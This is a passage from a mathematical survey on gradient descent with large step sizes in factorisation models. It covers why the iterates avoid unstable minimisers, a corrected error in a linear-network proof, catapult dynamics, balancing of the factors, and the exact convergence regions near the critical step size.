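Preimages of null sets under g are null if the Jacobian of g is invertible almost everywhere. Let S be the set of points where it is not invertible. Around each point outside S, the inverse function theorem gives a small ball on which g is one-to-one with a smooth inverse. Inside that ball, the preimage of a null set is the image of a null set under the smooth inverse, so it is null. Countably many such balls cover everything outside S, by Lindelöf's lemma again, and S itself is null by assumption. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, quote a theorem of Ponomarev that the converse also holds for continuously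 differentiable maps.

### The determinant for factorisation models

The Jacobian of g is not invertible where det(I − ηH(θ)) = 0. The factorisation loss is a polynomial in the parameters, so this determinant is too. The zero set of a polynomial has measure zero unless the polynomial is zero everywhere. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove this standard fact by induction on the number of variables. When all variables but one are fixed, the polynomial has finitely many roots in the last variable unless all its coefficients vanish. By the induction hypothesis, the fixed values for which they all vanish form a set of measure zero.

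So it is enough to show, for each step size, that the determinant is not the zero polynomial.

For two numbers it is

(1 − ηa²)(1 − ηb²) − η²(2ab − y)².

The coefficient of a²b² is η² − 4η² = −3η², which is never zero.

For two matrices, take any perfect fit (U, V) and rescale it to (cU, V/c). By the eigenvalue formula for perfect fits, the determinant there is the product of the factors

1 − η(c²σᵢ(U)² + σⱼ(V)²/c²)

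over all rows i and columns j of M. Each factor vanishes for at most four values of c, so the determinant is nonzero for all but finitely many c.

With three or more factors, every non-constant term of the loss has degree at least three. All second derivatives are therefore zero at the point where every parameter is zero, so the Jacobian of the gradient descent step has determinant 1 there.

This completes the proof. For every step size η above 1/σ₁, or above the corresponding threshold for a longer chain, gradient descent converges to a global minimiser only from a set of starting points of measure zero. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (Moon, 2026) uses the same combination of covering and preimages to rule out such convergence when the target has rank one.

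### What earlier proofs assumed

The method comes from work on saddle points. A strict saddle is a point with zero gradient and at least one negative Hessian eigenvalue λ. The multiplier 1 − ηλ then exceeds 1, so the point is unstable at any step size η. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) used the centre-stable manifold theorem to show that gradient descent with a sufficiently small constant step almost surely avoids strict saddles. According to Panageas and Piliouras, the proof required isolated saddles, a constant C that bounds the curvature everywhere, and η < 1/C. Under these conditions g is one-to-one with a smooth inverse, so the preimage step is immediate.

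The sharpness a² + b² of a factorisation loss has no upper bound C. Assuming a step size η below 1/C would also rule out unstable minimisers, because every minimiser would then have sharpness below 1/η.

Panageas and Piliouras removed the isolation condition and replaced the global curvature bound with a bound on a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. They kept η < 1/C on that region, so their avoidance theorem still covers no unstable minimiser. A separate theorem in the same paper states that when every local minimum has sharpness above γ, gradient descent can converge to local minima from almost every start only if η < 2/γ. The proof shows that otherwise every local minimum is unstable, and concludes directly from this. The argument also needs the preimage step, because instability is a local property and a distant region might still map onto the minimum.

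Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, applied the method to minimisers with sharpness above 2/η. Their theorem concerns a region in which every stationary point has either a negative Hessian eigenvalue or one above 2/η. It states that gradient descent from almost every start in the region converges to none of these points. They made two assumptions about g:

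- Preimages of null sets are null.
- At no stationary point is 1/η an eigenvalue of the Hessian, so that the Jacobian is invertible there.

Ahn and colleagues did not check either assumption for a particular model. The proof above establishes the first for factorisation, but the second is false in general. In the example with curvatures 17, 16.25, 5 and 4.25, the step size η = 0.2 makes 1/η equal to 5, which is one of the curvatures. Ahn and colleagues remark that a weaker condition is enough: the balls around the other stationary points must also cover the exceptional ones.

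Two more recent papers independently removed the second assumption. Both use an older version of the centre-stable manifold theorem, from *Invariant Manifolds* by Hirsch, Pugh and Shub (1977), that does not require g to be invertible near the fixed point. The argument with two separating orbits does not require invertibility there either.

Let g be a continuously differentiable map from a smooth manifold to itself whose differential Dg(x) is invertible for almost all x. Call a fixed point x* of g unstable if Dg(x*) has an eigenvalue λ with |λ| > 1. Musat and Boumal prove that the set of starting points from which the iteration x ↦ g(x) converges to an unstable fixed point has measure zero.

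Musat and Boumal show that, for gradient descent on any twice continuously differentiable loss on Euclidean space, almost every step size η satisfies the condition that Dg is invertible almost everywhere. For each θ, det(I − ηH(θ)) is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it vanishes for only finitely many step sizes. The pairs (θ, η) with a singular Jacobian therefore form a null set. By Fubini's theorem, for almost every η the Jacobian is singular only on a null set of θ. They apply this to strict saddles, but their theorem covers any unstable fixed point, including a minimiser that is too sharp for the step size.

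Bolte, Le and Pauwels (2025), in *Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalue filtering at equilibrium*, consider iterations of the form G(x) = Dx − ηq(x), where D is an invertible m × m matrix and q is a continuously differentiable, definable map from m-dimensional space to itself. Definable functions include polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and their compositions. By their theorem, for all but finitely many step sizes η > 0, the starting points from which the iteration converges to a fixed point where the Jacobian of G has spectral radius above 1 lie in a countable union of continuously differentiable surfaces of dimension at most m − 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue.

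Setting D to the identity and q to the gradient gives gradient descent, and other choices of D cover momentum. For gradient descent on a twice continuously differentiable, definable loss, Bolte and colleagues conclude that, for all but finitely many step sizes η and almost every starting point, if a run converges, every Hessian eigenvalue at its limit lies between 0 and 2/η. They assume more about the loss than Musat and Boumal, whose result excludes a null set of step sizes instead of a finite set.

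| Work | Loss | Step sizes | Why preimages of null sets are null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Bounded curvature, isolated saddles | Below 1/C | g has a smooth inverse |
| Panageas and Piliouras | Bounded curvature on an invariant region | Below 1/C | g has a smooth inverse |
| Ahn and colleagues | Twice continuously differentiable | Any that satisfies their assumptions | Assumed |
| Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar | Linear networks, squared loss | Above a threshold | Polynomial determinant |
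| Musat and Boumal | Twice continuously differentiable | Almost all | Determinant as a polynomial in η |
| Bolte and colleagues | Twice continuously differentiable, definable | All but finitely many | Finitely many critical values of the Hessian eigenvalues |

The preimage property is harder to prove for networks with activations such as ReLU, because the loss has kinks. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves it for such networks at almost all step sizes.

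### Step sizes that general theorems must leave out

An example in the appendix of Bolte and colleagues' paper shows why these theorems cannot cover every step size. The loss depends only on the distance t = ‖x‖ from the origin. It equals (t² − 1)² for t ≤ 2 and t² for t ≥ 3, and changes smoothly from one to the other in between. The origin is a local maximum with Hessian −4I, so the Jacobian of g there is (1 + 4η)I and the origin repels nearby points at every step size.

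At η = ½, however, gradient descent moves every starting point with ‖x‖ ≥ 3 to the unstable fixed point x − ½ · 2x = 0 in one step. The set of these starting points has infinite volume.

The unstable point in this example is a maximum, but a small change gives an unstable minimiser. Let the loss be 3t² near the origin and t² plus a constant for t ≥ 3, increasing smoothly in between. The curvature at the origin is then 6, above the limit 2/η = 4, yet gradient descent still jumps exactly to the origin from every start with ‖x‖ ≥ 3.

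The coincidence depends on the exact step size. At η = 0.51, the update in the outer region is x ↦ −0.02x, so a start at distance 3 from the origin lands at distance 0.06, and the origin then repels it. The problem at η = ½ arises because the Hessian has the eigenvalue 2 = 1/η throughout an open region. Bolte and colleagues show that, for a definable loss, only finitely many values can be an eigenvalue throughout an open region, so only finitely many step sizes can cause this problem. A factorisation loss has no such region for any η, because the determinant of I − ηH, where H is the Hessian, vanishes only on a null set.

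### An error in the proof for linear networks

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar tried to verify the assumptions of Ahn and colleagues for deep linear networks with squared loss. They conclude that, when the step size is above some threshold, gradient descent converges to a global minimiser only from a null set of starting points. The conclusion is correct, but one step of the proof is wrong, and the error remains in their latest version, from December 2024.

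The step is a theorem about the curvature far from the origin. It states that every nonzero Hessian eigenvalue grows without bound along any sequence of global minimisers that moves off to infinity. This is true for two numbers, where the only nonzero eigenvalue is a² + b². It is false for matrices. For M = diag(2, 1), take

U = diag(t, 1), V = diag(2/t, 1).

The nonzero eigenvalues are t² + 4/t², t² + 1, 1 + 4/t² and 2. At t = 10 they are 100.04, 101, 1.04 and 2. As t grows, the norm of the factors grows without bound, but the smallest nonzero eigenvalue tends to 1.

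The slip is in the appendix. The proof adds to the smallest eigenvalue a penalty that vanishes on the minimisers. It then rewrites the sum as a growing main term plus one remainder for each entry of M, and argues that every remainder is bounded below. To show this, it fixes the direction of θ and lets the length grow. Along the minimisers, however, the direction must change with the length, since otherwise the product would not stay equal to M. For a minimiser of a network with h layers, the remainder for an entry m of M is exactly

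−m²‖θ‖^(2h−2)(1 − ‖θ‖^(−h))².

This tends to minus infinity unless m = 0, so it can cancel the growth of the main term.

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use the false theorem in three places, all of which can be repaired.

They use it to find a step size above which every nonzero eigenvalue exceeds 2/η at every minimiser, but no such step size exists in general. For the same M, the fit U = diag(s, 1/s), V = diag(2/s, s) has the eigenvalue 5/s², which tends to zero as s grows. However, instability requires only one eigenvalue above 2/η, and the largest eigenvalue is never below the least sharpness, Lσ₁^(2−2/L). If the training inputs are not white, this lower bound is multiplied by the square of the smallest singular value of the data matrix. That value is positive under their assumption that the data matrix has full rank, so there is still a step size above which every minimiser is unstable.

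They also use it to argue that the Jacobian of g is invertible at every minimiser, as Ahn and colleagues require, but this is false too. At s = √(5η), the eigenvalue 5/s² equals 1/η, so for every step size the Jacobian is singular at some minimiser. The argument with two separating orbits does not need the Jacobian to be invertible.

Finally, they use it to show that the determinant is not the zero polynomial. This can instead be proved by rescaling (U, V) to (cU, V/c) for two factors, and by evaluating the determinant at θ = 0 for three or more. With two factors and non-white inputs, Musat and Boumal's argument still gives the preimage property at almost every step size.

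A weaker form of the theorem, in which only the largest eigenvalue must grow without bound as the parameters grow, holds for two factors but fails for three. With two factors, the largest eigenvalue is σ₁(U)² + σ₁(V)². With three, take W₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ, W₂ = diag(1, R) and W₃ = (1, 0), whose product is 1. The entry R affects neither the output nor its gradient with respect to the parameters, so the largest eigenvalue is 3 however large R is. The lower bound on the largest eigenvalue still holds, and the non-convergence result needs only this bound.

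### Starts that do converge, and runs that do not

A null basin need not be empty. Take y = 1 and η = 0.5, where minimisers with sharpness above 4 are unstable, and start at (2, −1). The error ab − y is −3, so the update gives

a = 2 − 0.5 · (−3) · (−1) = 0.5,
b = −1 − 0.5 · (−3) · 2 = 2.

The run lands exactly on (½, 2), whose sharpness is 4.25, and stays there. A computer reproduces this without rounding error because all the numbers have short binary expansions. From (2, −1.001), one update leads to about (0.4975, 2.001), with error −0.0045. At the next update the error grows in size to +0.0051, so the run has begun to move away.

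The starts that reach the hyperbola in exactly one update, for this y and η, satisfy

a² + b² = 2 + ½ab(ab − 1).

This is a curve, so it has no area. The starting points that need more updates lie on further preimages, and Liang and Montúfar show that these null basins have a fractal structure near the boundary of the convergence region.

The theorem also does not guarantee convergence, since a run can diverge even when stable minimisers exist. Ahn and colleagues ran gradient descent on the model ab with target 0, starting from (13, 0.01), with a step size equivalent to 4/150 ≈ 0.027 for the loss ½(ab)². At this step size, every point (a, 0) with |a| below about 8.7 is a stable minimiser, but the iterates quickly diverged.

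A bounded run need not converge either. It might cycle, or it might approach a continuum of unstable points without converging to any one of them. Moon points out that the centre-stable argument does not exclude the second possibility, since it applies only to runs with a single limit point. For the rank-one problem, Moon rules it out separately, using a family of nested regions that the iterates enter one after another.

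Minimisers with sharpness exactly 2/η, where the first-order rule is silent, also fall outside the theorem.

The theorem does not determine which stable minimiser a run reaches. The sharpness of the limit can be anywhere from the smallest possible value up to 2/η, and it depends on the whole path from the starting point. Near the boundary of the convergence region, Liang and Montúfar find that starting points arbitrarily close to each other can lead to minimisers of any sharpness in this range.

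## The view that large steps lead to flatter, more balanced minimisers

Many researchers hold that large steps, besides ruling out the sharpest minimisers, move the parameters along the valley towards flatter ones with more balanced factors. Exact arithmetic shows how this happens for a product of two numbers.

### Why instability removes imbalance

By the identity given earlier, one step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r = ab − y is the error. When 0 < η|r| < √2, this multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the step reduces the size of the imbalance. If η|r| is between 1 and √2, the multiplier is also negative, and the smaller factor becomes the larger one. If η|r| is above √2, the imbalance grows.

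At η = 0.5 and r = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.9975, and near a stable minimiser the errors shrink geometrically. If each error is half the previous one, the whole sequence reduces the imbalance by only a third of one per cent, so the run ends almost where gradient flow would.

Near an unstable minimiser, the error grows instead. For almost every starting point, if the run nevertheless converges, its limit has sharpness at most 2/η. A minimiser with imbalance c has sharpness √(c² + 4y²), so the multipliers must bring |c| down to at most √(4/η² − 4y²), which is 3.46 for y = 1 and η = 0.5.

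### A catapult worked by hand

The products z = ab and w = a² + b² are enough to follow a run. Multiplying out the updates of a and b gives

z′ = z − ηrw + η²r²z,
w′ = w − 4ηrz + η²r²w.

Take y = 1, η = 0.5, z = 1.1 and w = 5, so a ≈ 2.18 and b ≈ 0.50. The last column of the table gives √(c² + 4), the sharpness of the minimiser that gradient flow would reach from the current point.

| Step | ab | Error r | a² + b² | Imbalance c | Sharpness at the end of gradient flow |
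|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 4.49 | 4.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 4.79 | 4.48 | 4.91 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 4.88 |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 4.62 | 4.41 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 5.15 | 4.30 | 4.74 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 4.19 | 4.11 | 4.57 |
| 6 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 5.04 | 3.74 | 4.24 |
| 7 | 0.15 | −0.85 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.85 |
| 8 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 4.15 | 2.69 | 3.35 |
| 9 | 0.51 | −0.49 | 2.67 | 2.47 | 3.17 |
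| 10 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 3.33 | 2.32 | 3.06 |
| 11 | 0.88 | −0.12 | 2.89 | 2.29 | 3.04 |
| 12 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 3.11 | 2.29 | 3.04 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 3.04 | 2.28 | 3.04 |

The error changes sign with each step, and the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.36 before it falls to zero. The sum a² + b² alternately rises and falls, but the imbalance shrinks at every step. The run ends near (1.63, 0.61), whereas gradient flow from the same start would end near (2.17, 0.46), where the sharpness is 4.92.

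The final sharpness of 3.04 is well below the limit of 4. The last column first drops below 4 at step 7, when the error is largest. The error then decays over several steps, each of which reduces the imbalance further.

### How far below the limit a run ends

A rough calculation predicts the size of this overshoot. Let the sharpness in the last column be (2 + ε)/η, so that ε measures how far a point is above the limit. When ηy and ε are small, one step multiplies |r| by about 1 + ε and lowers ε by about 2η²r². This keeps ε² + 2η²r² nearly constant, so the run follows an ellipse in ε and r, and a run that starts at ε with a tiny error ends at about −ε. In the worked run ε goes from 0.46 to −0.48, even though ηy = 0.5 is not small.

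Starts further above the limit end up much flatter. The wide linear network of Lewkowycz and colleagues shows this. For one training example with target 0, let f be the output, n the width and λ the curvature, and set u = ηf/√n and v = ηλ. Their exact update equations become

u′ = (1 − v + u²)u,
v′ = v − (4 − v)u².

As long as v is below 4, the curvature falls at every step with a nonzero error. Above 4, both the curvature and the error grow, so 4/λ₀ is the largest usable step size in this model. Starting from v = 3 and u = 0.01, the error roughly doubles at each step until |u| reaches 0.89 at step 7. By then v is 2.48. It falls to 1.27 and then 0.26 over the next two steps, and settles at about 0.22, a ninth of the stability limit of 2. In a network with random initial weights, u starts at around 1/√n, so the growth phase takes a number of steps proportional to log n.

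Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for the same pattern in nonlinear networks, including a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix KKᵀ, averaged over the training examples. For step sizes above 2/λ₀, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the curvature dropped below 2/η. With ReLU activations, the largest usable step was about 12/λ₀ instead of 4/λ₀, a difference the linear model does not explain. They trained these networks on random batches, and the resulting gradient noise can favour flat minimisers by a separate mechanism, but the linear model shows the same drop in curvature without noise.

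### Longer products of numbers

The identity extends to a product of D numbers w₁, …, w_D. Each update subtracts ηr times the product of the other factors, and squaring gives

new (wᵢ² − wⱼ²) = old (wᵢ² − wⱼ²) × (1 − η²r²p²),

where p is the product of all factors except wᵢ and wⱼ. For two numbers p is 1. Every pair of factors therefore becomes more balanced as long as η|rp| is nonzero and below √2.

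Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, use this balancing to study the sharpness in the last column of the table, which is the value gradient flow would reach from the current point. They prove that this sharpness never increases, even while the loss oscillates, if the target is 1 and the start lies in a certain set. To do so, they order the factors by size and compare the squares of adjacent factors.

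1. A gradient descent step from a point in the set never widens any of the gaps between neighbouring squares.
2. Gradient flow preserves the gaps, so the perfect fit it would reach after the step has gaps no wider than the one it would have reached before.
3. The two fits have the same product. Narrower gaps then make the factors more even, and the sharpness 1/w₁² + … + 1/w_D² cannot be larger.

A point is in the set if gradient flow from it ends at a sharpness of at most √2 times the limit 2/η, and if there is a suitable bound B > 1 on the product. The point's product must lie between 0 and B, and one gradient descent step from any point on the same gradient flow path with a product in that range must give a product that is also in that range. The worked run starts outside the set because no B works on its initial path. A step from a point with ab close to 0 leads to ab ≈ 2.24, so B would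 have to be at least that large. The range would then include ab = 2, but a step from there makes the product negative. The run enters the set at step 7. The imbalance fell at every step before that, so being in the set is sufficient but not necessary for the imbalance to fall.

Kreisler and colleagues also tested the claim on a regression model whose parameters enter as squares. In 100 runs on random data, the quantity fell at about 78 per cent of the 70,539 recorded steps. The largest rise was about 0.1 per cent of 2/η.

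They also give a condition under which a run ends close to the limit. If, at some step in the set, the quantity is (2 − δ)/η with δ at most 0.4, and the loss is at most δ²/200, then the final sharpness is at least (1 − δ)2/η. At step 7 of the worked run, δ is 0.075, so the loss would have to be below 0.00003 to meet the condition. The loss is 0.36, and the run ends well below the limit.

Gradient descent behaves differently on a product of four numbers than on a product of two. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, studied ½(1 − xyzw)² with x = z and y = w at the start, equalities that gradient descent preserves. The error grows at a rate proportional to the excess sharpness, while a term proportional to the error's cube shrinks it. The error settles where these effects balance, at a size proportional to the square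 root of the excess. It therefore vanishes along with the excess, leaving little to reduce the sharpness further. The run follows a parabola, instead of the ellipse seen with two numbers, and stops just below the limit.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, for very small steps and a region of starting points sharper than the stability limit of 2/η, the final sharpness lies between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η. According to Kreisler and colleagues, the theorem covers only step sizes below 10⁻¹². In experiments, Zhu and colleagues saw similar behaviour at much larger steps. At η = 0.2, where the limit is 10, runs from a broad area of starting points all ended with sharpness within 0.1 of the limit.

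Large steps take gradient descent to a flatter minimiser than gradient flow would reach, but with more than two factors the run may stop almost as soon as the minimiser is flat enough to be stable.

### A convergence theorem with large steps

The argument from the imbalance identity assumed that the run converges. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved convergence for a positive number y modelled as the inner product of two vectors u and v. Their condition is

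η ≤ min{4/(‖u₀‖² + ‖v₀‖² + 4y), 1/(3y)},

where u₀ and v₀ are the starting vectors. Under it, gradient descent converges to a global minimiser from almost every start. Near a very unbalanced minimiser, ‖u₀‖² + ‖v₀‖² is close to the initial sharpness λ₀ and much larger than 4y, so the step can be almost 4/λ₀, twice the classical limit.

The proof has two phases. While the run is too far from balance, ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² falls either at every step or at every second step. The proof then divides the parameter space into regions and shows that the run moves from each of them into one where the loss falls steadily.

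Gradient descent's limit satisfies ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² ≤ 2/η. Since u·v = y there, ‖u − v‖² ≤ 2/η − 2y. Wang and colleagues call this the balancing effect. The first bound is the stability condition, which almost every convergent run satisfies anyway, so the theorem's main contribution is to prove convergence. At the largest permitted step, the bound on ‖u − v‖² is half of ‖u₀‖² + ‖v₀‖², provided that this sum is at least 8y.

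Their experiments show much stronger balancing than the theorem guarantees. One run used y = 1, vectors of ten entries with initial lengths 18 and 0.09, and η ≈ 0.0122. The distance ‖u − v‖ fell from 18.00 to 0.0154, while the theorem's upper bound is 12.7. ηλ was initially about 3.95, close to the upper end of the catapult range.

Further runs started from lengths of 9 and 1, 19 and 1, or 99 and 1, and used six step sizes for each pair. The three step sizes above 2/λ₀ narrowed the gap between the lengths, and larger steps narrowed it more. The three below 2/λ₀ left the gap almost unchanged.

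For y = 1 the theorem requires η ≤ 1/3, so it does not cover the worked run, but the run lies within the exact convergence region that Liang and Montúfar found.

### Gradient descent on the sharpness

A more general explanation applies near any smooth valley of minimisers. Let θ be the nearest minimiser to the current point and x the distance to it in the direction of largest curvature. The loss is about ½λ(θ)x², where λ(θ) is the sharpness at θ. At a fixed distance x, the loss is lower beside flatter minimisers, so its gradient has a component ½x²∇λ along the valley. One step therefore moves the nearest minimiser from θ to about

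θ − ½ηx²∇λ(θ).

This is a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with step size ½ηx². The speed of movement along the valley depends on the oscillation across it, so the movement stops when the oscillation does.

MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, made this precise for models with a single output, such as a product of several numbers. They used a normal form, a change of coordinates that simplifies the equations. In the new coordinates, the distance across the valley changes as

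x′ = (1 − ηλ)x + x³,

up to smaller terms. When ηλ is slightly above 2, the first term flips the sign of x and enlarges it, and the cubic term pulls it back. This keeps the oscillation bounded while the sharpness falls. The cubic term has this effect when a combination of the loss's second, third and fourth derivatives is positive. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, had already used an equivalent condition for functions of one variable.

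Let λ* be the least sharpness among the minimisers. MacDonald and colleagues prove three results for starts near a flattest minimiser.

- **Step size below 2/λ\*.** If the run starts beside an unstable minimiser, the sharpness falls below 2/η after finitely many steps. The run then converges at an exponential rate to a minimiser that is stable but not flattest.
- **Step size equal to 2/λ\*.** The run converges to the flattest minimiser, but its distance from it shrinks only like 1/√t after t steps.
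- **Step size slightly above 2/λ\*.** The parameters approach a permanent oscillation between two points on either side of the flattest minimiser.

For two numbers with y = 1, the middle case is η = 1. Solving the approximate equations there gives an error of about 0.7/√t and an imbalance of about 1.4/√t after t steps. At t = 10,000 the error is still around 0.007 and changes sign at every step.

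Gradient descent can therefore find the flattest minimiser from almost every start only at one exact step size, as *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) also points out for the two-number problem. In that paper's numerical runs at this step size, the iterates moved around the flat minimisers in an intricate pattern without converging. A finite run could look like this even if the iterates were converging, with an error that shrinks as slowly as 1/√t, although the convergence theorem covers only nearby starts.

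Chen and Bruna argue that steps larger than those of Wang and colleagues may balance the factors perfectly, because no minimiser is then stable and gradient descent has to oscillate around the flattest ones. The imbalance identity supports this when the two factors are single numbers. If the error does not tend to zero and η|r| stays below √2, the imbalance shrinks towards zero.

MacDonald and Vidal extended all three results to models with any number of outputs, including chains of matrices that satisfy the assumptions behind their description of the flattest set. Gradient descent oscillates along the top eigenvector, while deviations along the other curved directions shrink. They also repaired a flawed proof behind the 2025 normal form. The iterates behaved as the theorems predict in five runs of each case on chains of three 2 × 2 matrices.

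Most of the theorems require training to start "sufficiently close" to the flattest set but give no number. For steps slightly above 2/λ*, the 2025 theorem requires a start within a distance proportional to √(ηλ* − 2), which shrinks to zero as the step approaches the threshold. MacDonald and Vidal replaced this with a neighbourhood that does not shrink. MacDonald and colleagues see no reason to think that standard random initialisation lands in such a neighbourhood, and conjecture that early training leads there. MacDonald and Vidal say their results describe only the last stage of large-step training.

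### What balancing means for matrices

For two matrices, let R = UVᵀ − M be the error. The imbalance obeys an exact identity here too:

new (UᵀU − VᵀV) = old (UᵀU − VᵀV) + η²(VᵀRᵀRV − UᵀRRᵀU).

With two numbers, the added term always has the opposite sign to the imbalance, but with matrices it can have the same sign. For example, suppose the factors are the single columns u = (1.1, 0) and v = (1, 0), and the target has first column (1.1, 1) and second column zero. With step size η = 0.5, one step leaves v unchanged and changes u to (1.1, 0.5), so the imbalance grows from 0.21 to 0.46.

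Large steps can reduce imbalance without removing it. In the earlier example with U = diag(2, t) and V = diag(2, 1/t), the unbalanced fit at t = 2 is stable at η = 0.2, so runs that start close enough to it converge nearby and keep most of the imbalance. The fit at t = 3 is too sharp for this step size, so almost every run that starts near it moves away. Instability forces only the changes that bring the sharpness below the limit, so for matrices the argument that large steps lead to flatter minimisers is stronger than the argument that they lead to balanced ones.

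Wang and colleagues prove for general square matrices that, if gradient descent converges, its limit satisfies c(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) < 2/η for almost every starting point, where the constant c depends on the dimensions. They also state that c stays above a fixed positive number in every dimension when the target's size ‖M‖ is held constant, but this contradicts the sharpness formula. Let M be the n × n identity matrix divided by √n, so that ‖M‖ = 1. The balanced fit has ‖U‖² + ‖V‖² = 2√n and sharpness 2/√n, so it is stable for η up to √n. At step sizes close to √n, c can therefore be at most about 1/n. The condition σ₁(U)² + σ₁(V)² ≤ 2/η is a tighter form of the same constraint and has no such constant.

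Their experiments fitted a random 6 × 6 matrix with factors of 100 columns, starting from ‖U‖ = 1 and ‖V‖ = 9. Larger steps produced more nearly equal factors, so a large step can have this effect on matrices in practice.

For rank-one targets and single-column factors, convergence no longer needs to be assumed. Moon proves it for every step size η below 1/σ₁, from almost every start in an explicit region. The nested regions in the proof shrink towards the balanced factors, but at these step sizes gradient descent can still converge to an unbalanced minimiser.

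### Where the proofs apply

Each of these theorems covers a narrow case. The table lists their conditions, where S₀ is the initial sum of squares of all the parameters and λ₀ is the initial curvature.

| Work | Model | Step sizes | Starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Number y as a product of two vectors | At most 4/(S₀ + 4y) and 1/(3y) | Almost all | Converges to a minimiser with sharpness at most 2/η |
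| Wang and colleagues | Best rank-one fit to μ times the identity | At most 4/(S₀ + 4√7μ) and 1/(2√7μ) | Almost all | Converges, and the limit has sum of squares at most 2/η |
| Wang and colleagues | Any square matrix | Any at which the run converges | Almost all | Bounds the size of the limit |
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Two-layer linear network of very large width | Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀ | Random weights | Curvature falls below 2/η |
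| Kreisler and colleagues | Product of numbers with target 1 | Any that leaves a stable minimiser | The set described above | Sharpness at the end of gradient flow never rises |
| Zhu and colleagues | Four numbers in two equal pairs | Below 10⁻¹² | A region on the sharp side of the limit | Ends just below 2/η |
| MacDonald and colleagues | One output | Around 2/λ* | Near a flattest minimiser | The three results above |
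| MacDonald and Vidal | Several outputs, including matrix chains | Around 2/λ* | Near the flattest set | The three results above |
| Moon | Rank-one matrix, single-column factors | Below 1/σ₁ | Almost all in an explicit region | Converges to a global minimiser |

No entry proves that gradient descent converges for a general matrix from an ordinary random start when the step is too large for the nearby minimisers to be stable. The theorems that cover general matrices either assume convergence or start near the set of flattest minimisers, and those that allow distant starts require the target to be a single number or a very simple matrix.

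The gap matters less for the claim that the endpoint is flatter than the one gradient flow would reach. In every factorisation model, whenever gradient flow would end at an unstable minimiser, almost every large-step run that converges must end at a flatter one, because the sharpness at its endpoint cannot exceed 2/η. It has not yet been proved for general matrices that such runs converge, or how far below 2/η their final sharpness falls.

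The effect also depends on the starting point. From (0.1, 0.3) with y = 1, gradient flow already ends close to the flattest minimiser, and that endpoint is stable for every step size up to about 0.999. A large step can substantially change the final sharpness only if the factors start out unequal in size.

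## The view that the minimiser reached becomes unpredictable

The convergence theorems behind the balancing view cover only step sizes well below the largest at which gradient descent converges. Liang and Montúfar (ICLR 2026) studied gradient descent up to that limit and report that training near it has "no simple implicit biases, such as towards balancedness, minimum norm, or flatness". An implicit bias is a tendency of the algorithm to reach certain minimisers rather than others with the same loss.

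### The exact critical step size

Their main model fits a number y by the inner product of two vectors u and v, with loss ½(u·v − y)². Write r = u·v − y for the error and S = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² for the sum of squares, and let

Q = S + √(S² − 16yr).

For almost every start, the critical step size is

η* = min(1/|y|, 8/Q).

Gradient descent converges to a global minimiser when η is below η* and fails to when η is above it. Every minimiser is unstable when η exceeds 1/|y|. For any η below 1/|y|, the convergence region is the set where Q < 8/η, up to a set of measure zero.

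For the earlier start (2.5, 0.41) with y = 1, S = 6.418 and r = 0.025, so Q = 6.418 + √(41.19 − 0.40) = 12.80 and 8/Q = 0.625. The critical step size is therefore 0.625, since this is below 1/|y| = 1. The estimate from the curvature of the nearest minimiser was 0.31, and the convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues covers step sizes only up to 0.33. The earlier run used η = 0.5, for which the region is Q < 16, and this start lies inside it.

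The condition Q < 8/η is equivalent to

S − ηy(u·v) < 4/η − ηy².

For two numbers a and b, this region is the inside of an ellipse centred on the origin. With y = 1 and η = 0.5, its half-axes are √10 ≈ 3.16 along the line a = b and √6 ≈ 2.45 along a = −b. The stable minimisers all lie within distance 2 of the origin, so gradient descent converges from many points that are farther out than any of them.

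Moon gives a short proof that the ellipse is the boundary, for y = 1. For each δ between 0 and 2, consider the ellipse on which

δ(a² + b²) − δ²ab + δ² − 4

is zero. The expression is negative inside the ellipse and positive outside, and the ellipses shrink as δ grows. The one through a given point has δ = 8/Q. One update with step size η from a point on the ellipse changes the expression from zero to

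η(δ − η)(δ² − 4)(ab − 1)².

The factor δ² − 4 is negative. Therefore, if η < δ, Q falls and the new point lies strictly inside the ellipse, unless ab = 1 already. If η > δ, Q rises and the new point lies outside. If η = δ, the run never leaves the ellipse.

Inside the region, Q keeps falling but cannot drop below 4, so the decreases tend to zero. Almost every run then converges to a point on the hyperbola ab = 1. Outside the region, a run can stay bounded only if its error tends to zero. But every minimiser there has sharpness above 4/η, so the multiplier across the valley is below −3 and small errors at least triple at each step. The run therefore diverges unless it lands exactly on a minimiser.

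### Neighbouring starts with different endpoints

Two quantities determine how a run develops near the boundary. Let z = ηr be the scaled error, and let the margin m be 4 + η²yr − ηS, which is positive inside the region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In these variables, the update equations of Liang and Montúfar become

z′ = z(z² − 3 + m),
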